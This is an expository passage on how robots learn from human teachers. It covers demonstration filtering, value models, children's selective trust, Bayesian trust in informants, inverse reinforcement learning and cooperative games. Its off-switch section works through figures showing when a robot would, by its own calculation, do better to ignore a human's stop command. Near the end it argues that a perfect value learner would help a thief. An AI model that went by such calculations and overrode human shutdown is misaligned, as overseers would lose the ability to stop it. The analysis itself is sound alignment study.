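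Large general models also benefit from this kind of selection. Data that CUPID had selected using small policies improved $\pi_0$, so its broad earlier training had not made it robust to bad demonstrations. The method mainly requires trial runs and a calculation that takes about as much compute as training the policy.

The score $R$ can measure something other than technical success. If an engineer gave −1 to every trial run in which the robot takes cash, CUPID should trace those runs to Cal's ten demonstrations and mark the demonstrations for removal. Agia and colleagues did not test this use, and it would also remove Ana's identical demonstrations of fetching money for the hairdresser.

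### Movements a robot cannot copy

Ana may swing the tablet box round faster than the robot's arm can follow. Her demonstration is good, but a robot that copies it will fail. This problem is common with hand-held grippers like those in Xiaomi's project, because the person records the demonstration without a robot and can move freely.

Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, score each movement by whether the robot could reproduce it. The robot first follows random paths and records which commands produce which movements. One model learns from this to infer the command for a desired movement, and another learns to predict where a command will take the gripper. For each moment of a human demonstration, the method infers a command, predicts its result $\tilde p$ and compares that with the person's actual position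 $p$:

$$f = \exp\left(-\frac{|\tilde p - p|}{\sigma}\right)$$

It calculates $f$ for each of three position and three rotation coordinates, then averages the six values. A perfect match scores 1, and an error equal to the scale $\sigma$ scores about 0.37.

Teachers can use a demonstration's feasibility score to improve it. The gripper's handle vibrates when they exceed the robot's limits, and a coloured replay afterwards shows which parts the robot could not follow. Training then gives less weight to any infeasible movement that remains. Feedback can preserve a lesson that filtering would discard, because the teacher can repeat the movement more slowly.

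Takahashi and colleagues report that, in experiments with 15 people and two tasks, performance improved by more than 3.2 times compared with learning without this feedback. The ratio alone doesn't show how reliable the robot became, since a rise in success from 10% to 32% gives the same ratio as a rise from 30% to 96%.

### Models that score progress

Demo-SCORE and CUPID both need someone to judge whether each trial run succeeded. Developers increasingly train models to judge this from video, and also use these models to select demonstrations. They call them value models, where "value" is a score for how well the robot is meeting a stated goal or progressing towards it. This score is close to expected task success and has nothing to do with human values.

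Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, tested such models on 2,792 recordings of 35 two-armed tasks, 20 with real robots and 15 in simulation. The best models judged outcomes well. Without any example of the task, Flora, a model trained to grade robot tasks, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6.1 Sol both gave a successful run a higher final score than an unsuccessful one in about 90% of pairs.

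The models were worse at checking whether a recording matched its instruction. The researchers kept the video the same but changed the object, action, placement or constraint in the instruction. Flora ranked the correct instruction above all the altered ones in 70% of cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 47%. RoboMeter, a 2026 model, learns partly from comparisons between runs, much as T-REX does. It ordered 81% of successes and failures correctly, but ranked the correct instruction first in 29% of cases. This matters if Cal labels his recording "bring the tablets", because only a model that connects the words to the objects would detect the mismatch.

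Some models appeared to track the passage of time more than progress. For example, TOPReward-32B's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the order of events in successful runs. When the researchers played the videos forwards and then backwards, so that the scores should have risen and then fallen, the average correlation was only 0.25.

The models had the most trouble scoring recordings of failures. In one type of recording, the robot makes a mistake, tries to correct it, fails and carries on. The model's score should fall at the mistake, rise during the attempted correction and fall again when the correction fails. Other recordings show a successful correction or no attempt at all. No model got the whole pattern of rises and falls right in more than 39% of cases, while guessing up or down at random would succeed in about one in six. Several models raised their scores during an attempted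 correction but often did not lower them when it failed. An engineer using such a model to choose training data might keep a recording in which Ben drops the box, tries to retrieve it and continues without it.

### Wrong instructions

A teacher can also make mistakes while guiding a robot live. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, studied a robot that learns a task and the meaning of the teacher's gestures at the same time. After each action, the teacher indicates whether it was right, and the robot raises or lowers its preference for that action. If the robot has seen several gestures in the same state, it uses the most frequent one, so an occasional mistake has little effect. It follows a gesture only when it is more certain of the gesture's meaning than of its own policy.

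In simulation, the researchers replaced some of the teacher's instructions with random wrong ones while keeping all the feedback correct. The table shows how many steps it took for 99% of 1,000 simulated robots to learn each task.

| Instructions | Sorting objects | Finding the way through a maze |
|---|---|---|
| None, only feedback | 503 | 393 |
| All correct | 103 | 39 |
| 10% wrong | 329 | 49 |
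| 30% wrong | 568 | 253 |
| 50% wrong | 1,011 | 1,756 |

Najar and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates up to about 30% wrong instructions. At that level, 97% of sessions still went faster than they would have without instructions, although the slowest sorting robots did worse. With half the instructions wrong, the robots would have learned faster from feedback alone. The feedback itself carries no information if half of it is wrong.

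These errors were random, and an instruction counted as wrong only if it differed from the action the simulated teacher preferred. By that measure, Cal makes no errors when he directs the robot to the cash drawer, and his approving feedback would confirm each instruction.

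## Judging whether a teacher can be trusted

Since the robot counts no errors in Cal's instructions, it might do better to judge Cal himself. People often do this, for instance when they go back to a neighbour whose advice has been right before.

A teacher's reliability is the probability that what she says or shows is correct. ILEED estimates how expertly someone moves within one task, but reliability belongs to the person, and a robot can estimate it only from cases where it later finds out the right answer. Suppose it has checked $n$ of a teacher's statements and $k$ were correct. If every reliability from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), the best estimate is

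$$\hat r = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

If Ben names seven of ten household objects correctly, his estimated reliability is 8/12, or 0.67. A teacher with no record starts at 1/2, and one correct answer raises that only to 2/3, so a lucky guess has limited effect.

### Competence, honesty and good will

*Children's selective learning from others* notes that people can give wrong information because they are mistaken, ignorant or deliberately deceitful. A teacher is competent if she knows the subject, and honest if she says what she believes. She has good will if she wants to do right by the people her teaching affects.

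Ben is honest and kind but not very competent. Cal is competent and may also be honest, since "the cash is in the top drawer" is true, but he lacks good will. A daughter who falsely tells the robot that the front door is broken, so that her mother won't go out after dark, has good will but is not honest. A track record of correct and incorrect statements doesn't separate competence from honesty, and it may not reflect good will at all.

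### How children choose whom to believe

Robot models of trust draw on experiments with young children. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments with 119 children. In the first, children watched a film in which one person named three familiar objects correctly and another named them incorrectly. The two then gave conflicting names for objects the children had never seen. Four-year-olds expected the accurate speaker to be right again, asked her for information and accepted her names, while three-year-olds did not. In the second experiment, both age groups preferred a speaker who knew the names of familiar objects to one who admitted not knowing them.

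Later studies found selective trust in three-year-olds too. According to Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), three-year-olds mistrust anyone who makes a single error, whereas four-year-olds track how often each person is wrong. The formula for $\hat r$ is closer to the four-year-olds' strategy. Corriveau and Harris (2009) found that children still preferred the accurate speaker up to a week later. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2019) pools 51 studies of children aged three to six and reports medium-to-large effects for selective trust.

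Children also seem to distinguish ignorance from error. *What I don't know won't hurt you* (Kushnir and Koenig, 2017) found that children accepted new claims from speakers who had earlier said they didn't know the names of familiar objects. A robot could do the same by leaving "I don't know" out of both $k$ and $n$, so that it doesn't penalize teachers for admitting what they don't know.

Children's trust in a teacher can depend on whether it is a person or a robot, as well as on its track record. In Li and Yow's (2024) *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, 120 Singaporean children aged three to five watched either a person or a robot name familiar objects correctly or incorrectly. The robot was NAO, a small humanoid, and the human speaker matched her movements to it (Asia Research News, *Robots versus humans*). Children of all ages trusted an accurate robot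 about as much as an accurate person. After errors, the younger half (below about four and a half) trusted the robot less than the person, while the older half distrusted both about equally. *Living in a digital ecology* reports a similar pattern, in which three- and four-year-olds judged robots and voice assistants by their accuracy but kept trusting people who had been wrong. A robot that judged teachers the way a three-year-old does would therefore place too much trust in inaccurate people.

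These naming games mainly test how children respond to incompetence. In 2011 Kimberly Vanderbilt, David Liu and Gail Heyman tested how children respond to dishonesty, using 30 three-year-olds, 30 four-year-olds and 30 five-year-olds. The children watched a video of one adult advising another on which of two boxes held a sticker. A "helper" always pointed to the right box and a "tricker" to the wrong one. The same person then advised the child. New America's *How do Young Children Develop Trust and Distrust?* (2011) reports that three-year-olds trusted 94% of helpers and 91% of trickers. Four-year-olds could identify the tricker as a liar but often took his advice anyway. Only the five-year-olds used what they had seen, but they were generally wary and trusted even the helper just 60% of the time.

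### A robot in the sticker game

In 2016 Massimiliano Patacchiola and Angelo Cangelosi proposed a mathematical model of the children's choices in this game. Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019), in *Would a robot trust you?*, built it into Pepper, a humanoid robot that sat at a table opposite its informants. They told each informant either always to help or always to trick. The robot works in four steps:

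1. The informant puts a sticker on the left or right of a mat and points to one side. The robot looks there, whatever it has seen before, and stores the sticker's position and the hint. It does this six times per informant, with the sticker three times on each side.
2. The robot adds to each record what the informant believed. In its "mature" version, it assumes that anyone who gave a wrong hint believed the opposite of what he indicated. In its "immature" version, it assumes that he believed his own hint.
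3. It turns these counts into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. The informant's belief $X_I$ affects his hint $Y_I$. The hint and the robot's own belief $X_R$ affect where the robot searches, $Y_R$. Each informant has a separate network.
4. When someone gives a new hint, the robot recognises the face, calculates the probability of each search from that person's network and chooses the more probable one.

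The two versions stand for children with and without a developed theory of mind, the ability to attribute to others beliefs and intentions that differ from one's own. The table shows the robot's probabilities after an informant points left.

| | Helper points left | Tricker points left |
|---|---|---|
| Mature robot searches left | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Mature robot's estimate that he believes "left" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
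| Immature robot searches left | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Immature robot's estimate that he believes "left" | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The formula for $\hat r$ reproduces these figures. In three trials the helper pointed left and the sticker was there, so searching left gets $(3+1)/(3+2) = 0.8$. The robot has no record of a helper pointing left with the sticker on the right, so that case gets 0.5. Since the robot doesn't yet know where the sticker is, it averages the two to get 0.65.

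The mature robot can also use the network to infer the tricker's behavior and knowledge from the sticker's location. If it sees the sticker on the left, it estimates a probability of 0.62 that the tricker will point right and 0.57 that he knows the sticker is on the left.

Vinanzi and colleagues conclude that their robot obtained the same results as the children. It reproduces the main pattern, in which the mature version rejects the tricker's advice and the immature version accepts it, but it differs from the children in some details. The robot always takes the more probable option, so it follows a helper every time, while five-year-olds did so only 60% of the time. It also has no setting that reproduces the behavior of the four-year-olds, who spotted the tricker but still took his advice.

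A more serious weakness is that the researchers programmed the mature version to record every wrong hint as a deception in the second step, so the robot never works out for itself that anyone is lying. If Ben honestly mixed up left and right, his network would be identical to a tricker's. Vinanzi and colleagues write that the variable for the informant's belief lets the robot tell trickery from honest error. The network's structure would allow this, but the robot would need separate evidence of what the informant knew, such as whether he was in the room when someone moved the sticker. No informant was told to make honest mistakes, so the experiment could not test whether the robot can tell them from trickery.

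Patacchiola and Cangelosi (2022) continue this line of work in *A Developmental Cognitive Architecture for Trust and Theory of Mind*. They want robots in real settings to tell informants apart and learn from the reliable ones.

### Trust in strangers

A new informant has no record, so Vinanzi and colleagues' robot builds one from its memories of other people. It first gives each remembered episode $\varepsilon$ an importance

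$$v = \frac{|I(\varepsilon) - H|}{\Delta t + 1}$$

where $I(\varepsilon) = -\log_2 P(\varepsilon)$ measures how surprising the episode was for that informant, $H$ is the average surprise of all that informant's episodes, and $\Delta t$ is the time since it happened. The robot forgets episodes with $v$ up to 0.005, keeps one copy of those up to 0.3, two copies up to 0.6 and three copies above that.

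Suppose someone helped the robot seven times and tricked it once. Ignoring which side the sticker was on, the trick has a surprise of $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits and each helpful hint has a surprise of 0.19 bits, so the average is 0.54 bits. Four time steps later, the trick has an importance of $(3 - 0.54)/5 = 0.49$ and counts double, while a helpful hint has an importance of 0.07 and counts once. The robot forgets a helpful hint after about 70 steps and the trick after about 490.

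To judge a stranger, the robot draws five episodes from this weighted memory, adds a copy of each with left and right swapped, and trains a new network on all ten. Vinanzi and colleagues chose ten because fewer episodes would make the robot gullible and many more would make it slow to change its mind. In simulation, they gave the robot groups of eight acquaintances, ranging from all helpers to all trickers, and generated networks for 100 strangers per group. The more helpers the robot had known, the more it trusted strangers.

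This is sensible if strangers resemble the people the robot already knows. But in the resident's flat, Cal would benefit from Ana's honesty on his first visit. After a few bad visitors, a new carer would start under suspicion because of what other people did. Vinanzi and colleagues call this first impression a "prejudice" and want it to be firm but changeable.

A robot can also trust a familiar teacher for too long after he becomes unreliable. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, suggest that children may build up so much trust in familiar people that a few errors would hardly lower it. The estimate $\hat r$ also falls slowly. After 200 correct statements followed by ten false ones, it is still 201/212, or 0.95. In Vinanzi and colleagues' system, the robot stops trusting an informant only when his misleading hints outnumber his helpful ones. If the robot counted only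 the latest 20 statements, it would detect the change sooner, but it would also forget an old betrayal sooner.

### Combining several teachers

Teachers often disagree, but a robot can weigh their answers by reliability. Suppose it has to find out whether the blue box holds the evening tablets, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. A teacher with reliability $r$ who says yes multiplies the odds of yes by $r/(1-r)$, and one who says no divides them by the same factor. Ana, whose reliability is 0.9, says yes, which multiplies the odds by 9. Three visitors, each with a reliability of 0.6, say no. Each divides the odds by 1.5, so together they divide them by $1.5^3$, or about 3.4. The odds of yes are then 9 to 3.4, which makes yes 73% probable.

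With six such visitors, the factor for no rises to $1.5^6$, or about 11.4, and the robot should believe them over Ana if they are independent, meaning that one visitor's error does not make another's more likely. If all six are repeating one message from a family group chat, they count as one opinion, with a factor of 1.5. The correct odds are then 9 to 1.5, so yes is 86% probable, and a robot that counts six opinions will wrongly leave the right tablets in the cupboard.

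A track record can reveal whether one teacher copies another. Two independent teachers with a reliability of 0.6 should both be wrong on 16% of yes-or-no questions ($0.4 \times 0.4$). If one always copies the other, they are both wrong on 40%. Over 25 shared questions, independent teachers would make about four joint errors and copying teachers about ten, so the robot needs quite a long record to be confident. It also has to record each teacher's answer to each question, since a separate average for each teacher would not show the overlap. Some researchers instead pool testimony with Dempster-Shafer theory, which distinguishes no evidence from balanced evidence.

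The same arithmetic shows why a tricker can be useful. If someone with a reliability of 0.1 says yes, the odds of yes are multiplied by 1/9, which is as informative as Ana saying no. This works because the question has only two answers. If the tablets could be in any of ten boxes, a tricker's hint would rule out only one.

### What a good record leaves out

Suppose Cal teaches the robot the names of ten household objects on his first visit and gets every one right. Starting from a uniform prior, the robot estimates his reliability at 11/12, which gives odds of 11 to 1 that he is right. The next day he tells the robot that visitors may take cash from the drawer, and Ana says they may not. If the robot pools their answers as it did for the tablets, the odds favor Cal's answer by 11 to 9.

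The mistake is to treat a record about names as evidence of good will. Suppose one visitor in 20 is a thief, and that thieves and honest visitors alike have a 90% chance of naming all ten objects correctly. After Cal's perfect score, the probability that he is a thief is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.9} = 0.05$$

which is exactly what it was before. If thieves take more care over the names because they want the robot's trust, the perfect score even counts slightly against him.

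Children seem prone to the same mistake. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) review evidence that young children expect nice people to be knowledgeable and knowledgeable people to be nice. *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger*, a field test with 240 children aged three to six, suggests that this could be dangerous. An unfamiliar woman told each child something the child knew to be true or false, then tried to lead the child to another part of the school grounds. Children were less willing to go with her if she had been wrong, and this effect grew with age. They were reluctant to go with a male stranger whether or not he had been accurate. Because the study compared only accurate and inaccurate strangers, it can't show whether false statements made children less willing to follow a stranger, which would be reasonable, or true ones made them more willing, which would not.

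One remedy is for the robot to keep a separate record of a teacher's reliability in each subject. Hermes and colleagues also describe children from the age of three who asked a person good at naming toys for a toy's name, and a person good at fixing toys to repair it. If the robot did this, it would not count Cal's ten correct names as a reason to trust Cal about medicines or money. *Epistemic or interpersonal?*, a study of 134 children aged five to seven, suggests that children take longer to learn to separate a person's knowledge from their kindness. Seven-year-olds matched their trust to the task, but five-year-olds were less willing to learn from someone who was mean.

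Even if the robot kept a separate record of each informant's good will, someone would have to decide what counts as good. In the sticker game, the robot looks at the side of the mat that the informant pointed to and checks whether the sticker is there. When Cal says that the cash is in the top drawer, the robot opens the drawer and finds it, so by the standard of the game he is a perfect helper. Ana would be a tricker if she pointed the robot to the wrong drawer to protect the money. To record Cal's hint as bad, the robot would need a rule about other people's property, and it could not learn that rule from correct hints, however many it received. *Content counts* (2020) makes a related point about children, arguing that research on selective trust needs to include how they judge character and reason about morality.

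A robot could partly judge whether to trust a teacher by looking at incentives. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* reports that from about the age of five, children begin to mistrust people whose interests oppose their own, such as opponents in a game. A robot might detect, without any moral theory, that Cal gains from his lesson and the resident loses. But the hairdresser also gains when the robot fetches her fee from the drawer, so a conflict of interest is only a reason to check with someone.

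The robot could also record how often the resident objects to what each teacher has taught it. But she would not object to Cal's first theft until she noticed the missing money, and she might object more often to a nurse who rightly insisted on an unpleasant medicine than to Cal.

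## Inferring what the teacher wants

A teacher's track record shows how often she is right, but not what she is trying to achieve. In value learning, a robot infers her aim by finding a reward function that would explain her behaviour. Suppose Ana brings the resident hot tea and takes the long way round the resident's chair. If the robot infers that she wants to keep the tea away from the resident until the cup is on the table, it can find a good path even after someone moves the chair.

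### From behaviour to a reward function

The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot is given a reward function and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, it observes a person's behaviour and infers the reward function. Stuart Russell posed this problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng developed methods for solving it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the person behaves optimally, meaning that no other behaviour would earn her more reward.

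Number the actions so that $a_1$ is the one the teacher takes in each state. Her behaviour is optimal for a list of rewards $R$, one per state, exactly when every other action $a$ satisfies

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0$$

$P_a$ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ gives the total future reward from each state if the teacher keeps taking action $a_1$. Her action must therefore lead, on average, to states at least as good as any other action would.

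Many reward functions pass this test. If Ana always leaves the cup beside the resident and never on the window sill, and the cup then stays where it is, the condition reduces to $R(\text{resident}) \ge R(\text{sill})$. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every behaviour is optimal when all rewards are zero. Ng and Russell preferred reward functions that make the teacher's action much better than the alternatives, and that keep rewards small, with most states at zero. Both preferences are reasonable ways to choose among the functions that pass, but Ana's behaviour gives no evidence for either.

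For some purposes the robot doesn't need to know the teacher's true reward function. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can perform almost as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, and Ana's trips average 40 seconds and 1.5 metres from the chair. If the robot's trips have the same averages, they earn the same reward as hers on average, whatever weights she gives to time and distance.

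### The noisy-rational model

People make mistakes, so one odd action by the teacher should not rule out a reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) therefore gives every candidate reward function a probability and treats each of the teacher's actions as evidence. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presents another probabilistic method, which assumes as little as possible beyond the demonstrations.

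Both methods use a version of the noisy-rational model. If a teacher with reward function $R$ chooses from a set of options $C$, the probability that she picks $c$ is

$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

The probability of a choice is proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the choice's reward. With $\beta = 0$ the teacher chooses at random, and with a very large $\beta$ she almost always chooses the best option. T-REX, which learns from rankings, uses this formula with two options and $\beta = 1$.

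Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a justification for the exponential formula. If the robot knows only that a teacher's choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average, the formula assumes as little else about her as possible, because it gives her choices the highest entropy consistent with that average. The larger the shortfall, the lower the beta.

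After seeing a choice, the robot updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(c \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

In the tea example, the robot considers two reward functions for Ana:

| | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| She cares about distance from the chair | 2 | 0 |
| She cares about speed | 0 | 1 |

Before the trip, the robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to Ana caring about distance and 0.5 to her caring about speed. With a beta of 1, someone who cares about distance takes the long route with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$, and someone who cares about speed does so with probability $1/(1+e) = 0.27$. Ana takes the long route, so the probability that she cares about distance rises to $0.88/(0.88+0.27)$, or about 0.77.

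With a beta of 0.1, the robot expects behaviour to be much more random. The two probabilities are then 0.55 and 0.475, and the probability of the distance hypothesis rises only to about 0.54. The robot would need about eight such trips to become as confident as it was after one trip with a beta of 1. Three trips with a beta of 1 would raise the probability of the distance hypothesis to 0.97.

The robot also has to act while it is still unsure. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot that can learn nothing more should follow the best policy for the average of the candidate reward functions. At even odds, the long route is worth $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ on average and the short one $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. So the robot should take the long route before it has seen Ana carry anything, and switch to the short one only if the probability that she cares about distance falls below one third.

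A real task has far too many possible reward functions to list. Ramachandran and Amir's program moves randomly among them, spending more time on the probable ones, and averages those it visits. They tested it on simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using one expert that had stopped learning before its behaviour was optimal and another that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The program's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies were better. No people took part, so the experiments test the mathematics more than its use with human teachers.

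### Comparisons, corrections and ratings

Jeon and colleagues argue that the formula covers much more than demonstrations. They call a piece of teaching a reward-rational choice if the robot can treat it as an approximately rational choice among options. The engineer has to specify the options the teacher had and the robot behaviour each one stands for.

| Teaching | The teacher's options | What each option stands for |
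|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | All the paths she could have shown | That path |
| Comparison | The two paths on show | That path |
| Correction | All the pushes she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly by the push |
| Rating | Approve or disapprove | The robot's path, or the path she expected |
| Instruction | All the instructions she could have given | Every path that fits the words, with equal probability |
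| Switching off | Stop the robot or do nothing | Standing still from then on, or carrying on |

A comparison is the simplest case. If Ana watches videos of the two tea routes and prefers the long one, the robot does the same calculation as before and again gets 0.77.

To correct the robot, the teacher pushes its arm away from the chair while the arm is moving. Many older systems gave way to the push without learning anything about the reward. Here the robot works out how its whole path would change if the push spread smoothly to the points before and after it. It then infers which reward functions would make that new path better than the paths other pushes would have produced. On the next trip, it can stay away from the chair from the beginning.

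Ratings need more care because people tend to judge a robot against their expectations. Suppose the robot takes the short route and Ana, who expected the long one, disapproves. The robot treats her disapproval as a choice of the long route over the short one, which again gives 0.77.

The same reasoning helps with spoken instructions. A robot could obey "Keep away from the chair" by taking the long route or by not moving at all. But if Ana had wanted the robot to stay put, she would probably have said so. A robot that considers what else she could have said is more likely to bring the tea.

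A robot could use the state of a room as evidence of what people want, even before anyone starts to teach it. Jeon and colleagues mention shoes lined up at an entrance, which somebody must have taken the trouble to arrange, and an untrodden carpet, which people have presumably avoided.

A robot can also combine different kinds of teaching by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate beta for each kind. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. The teacher's choice of one kind over another can also be informative. If Ana hits the off switch when she could have given the arm a gentle push, the robot's plan was probably very bad.

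The robot may be wrong about which options the teacher had. If a laundry basket blocked the short route, Ana had to take the long one, so its probability is 1 whether she cares about distance or speed. The robot should then keep its estimate at 0.5, but it will raise it to 0.77 if it hasn't noticed the basket.

Researchers still use this approach. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the formula to demonstrations, comparisons and switching the robot off, and chooses both environments and feedback by how much they reveal about the reward. The environment matters in the tea example too. If the chair were in a far corner, both routes would keep well clear of it, so Ana's choice between them would reveal little about how much she values distance.

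RoboMeter, the 2026 model that scores robot videos, also learns partly from comparisons. It was much better at recognising success than at matching a recording to its instruction.

### All teaching as evidence

Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014) took a similar view some years earlier in *A social learning formalism*. They treat demonstrations, button presses, spoken comments, glances and facial expressions as "information sources" that give ambiguous evidence of what the teacher wants done. Even an engineer's reward function is only an approximation for the robot to interpret.

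How a robot interprets its teacher matters when the teacher gives ratings. *Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017) describes an experiment in which a simulated agent moved to a bad place and then took several good steps back to where it started. People gave more praise than blame over the whole loop. Suppose Ana scolds the robot once for spilling tea and then praises each of four steps in wiping it up. A robot that adds up her ratings gains three points per spill and has a reason to spill more. If it instead treats each rating as a judgement of that particular action, it learns not to spill and to wipe up any spills that happen.

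Cederborg and Oudeyer also want the robot to learn how each teacher uses her signals. Suppose the robot takes the short route and Ana presses the approval button. She may be judging the route, in which case she approves of right actions 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time. Or she may just be encouraging the robot, in which case she approves 90% of the time whatever it does. If the robot assumes she is judging the route, the probability that she cares about distance drops from 0.5 to 0.1. If it considers both explanations equally likely, the probability drops only to 0.36.

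Later Ana tells the robot plainly that she wants it to keep hot tea away from the chair. The robot can now infer a 0.9 probability that her earlier button press was encouragement, and interpret her next press with that in mind. A robot can thus use a signal it understands well to interpret one it understands less well.

Cederborg and Oudeyer measure success by the teacher's informed preferences, which are roughly what she would want the robot to do if she knew and understood everything she considers relevant to its choice. In their example, a robot cleans a flat and the owner is delighted, but he doesn't know that the noise disturbed the neighbours. If he would have objected had he known, the robot chose badly. Cederborg adds the case of a man who eats sweets in front of the television. This predictably damages his teeth, but he probably doesn't want a robot to help him damage them more efficiently.

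Informed preferences are a better target than approval, but they are harder to observe. Cederborg and Oudeyer give exact formulas for success in the simplest settings, but they accept that no sensor or function will give a robot a score for how well it has done with a real person in a real home.

### A game in which only the human knows the reward

So far the robot has mostly watched the teacher work and interpreted what it saw. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with this. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could end up wanting coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, making coffee efficiently is not an efficient way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a good learner would ask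 what the button with the steam symbol does.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes teaching as a game between a human and a robot. The reward for each round is $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$ that stands for what the human wants. At the start, the human knows $\theta$ and the robot has only a probability for each possible value. In every round, both players act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. The robot can therefore do well only by giving the human what she wants, and she has an incentive to choose actions that reveal what she wants so that the robot can help her more.

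In a small example, a human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The human's $\theta$ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples.

If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to do whatever is best for her in that round would infer only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1.00, but the robot infers that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 in her own round and gains 4.1 in the robot's. The best way to teach a task is therefore sometimes to perform it slightly less well.

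Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the same idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The expert demonstrations maximized reward, while the instructive ones gave up some reward to show the robot more of what was valuable, for instance by visiting two good areas instead of staying in the best one. Robots that learned from the instructive demonstrations lost less reward from not knowing the true reward function, though both teacher and learner were programs.

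People may find it hard to teach like this. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) objects that teaching optimally requires a person to consider how the robot learns as well as how to do the task, and that simply doing the task well could be easier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their best solutions assume both players follow an agreed strategy, and that nobody can program a human to do this.

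### Why the robot should ask and defer

A robot in this game has a reason to ask questions, even though no rule requires it to. In the earlier example of the two tea routes, suppose Ana is equally likely to care about distance or speed. If the robot acts on its best guess, it takes the long route and earns 1 on average. If it asks Ana first and she answers truthfully, it earns 2 if she cares about distance and 1 if she cares about speed. That averages 1.5, which is 0.5 more than it earns by guessing.

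After the robot has watched Ana take the long route once, with a beta of 1, the question is worth only 0.23. If a question annoys her enough to count as a loss of 0.3, the robot should ask before the demonstration but not after it.

Similar reasoning explains why the robot should let people stop it. In 2017 the same four researchers described a one-round game in which a robot carries out its plan unless a human switches it off. Suppose the robot is about to carry hot tea past the resident's chair. The plan is worth 1 if the resident only wants her tea quickly and −2 if she minds having it so close. Standing still is worth 0.

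If the odds are even that the resident only wants speed, going ahead is worth −0.5 on average. The robot can instead defer to her by announcing its plan and letting her stop it. It then earns 1 if she lets it continue and 0 if she stops it, for an average of 0.5, which is better than going ahead or standing still. Even when the robot is 90% sure that she only wants speed, deferring is worth 0.9 and going ahead 0.7.

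The advantage of deferring depends on the robot's uncertainty and the resident's judgement. Once the robot is certain what she wants, it gains nothing by letting her stop it. If she makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, deferring is worth only 0.57 to a robot that is 90% confident, so by its own calculation it would do better to ignore her. An engineer who wants a robot that always stops on command would have to build that in separately.

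### Why wanted is not the same as right

Value learning can tell Cal from Ana, which a measure of skill cannot, but only if the robot sees more than the drawer. Ana gives the money to the hairdresser, while Cal puts it in his pocket. Suppose Cal has taken cash five times, always while Ana was out, and she is out half the time. If he didn't care whether she was there, the probability that she would be out all five times is $0.5^5$, or about 0.03. If he was trying to avoid her and managed it 90% of the time, the probability is 0.59. A robot that started out considering these two explanations equally likely can now be about 95% sure that Cal is avoiding Ana.

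The robot has now correctly inferred that Cal wants the resident's cash and doesn't want Ana to see him take it. What it does with this knowledge is the main objection to value learning as a guide to what is right to learn:

1. A value learner tries to maximise its teacher's reward function.
2. Cal is the teacher, and his reward function gives a high score to cash in his pocket and no weight to the resident's loss.
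3. If inference is perfect, the robot learns exactly this reward function.
4. The best policy for this reward function takes the cash.
5. Therefore, a robot that infers Cal's aims perfectly will steal for him.

It will also be better at stealing than a robot that just copies him, because it can look for the money if the resident moves it and wait until Ana goes out.

The third premise is unrealistic, but it favors value learning because it assumes the method works. The fourth holds as long as theft has little downside for Cal and no separate rule limits what the robot may do. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the first two premises.

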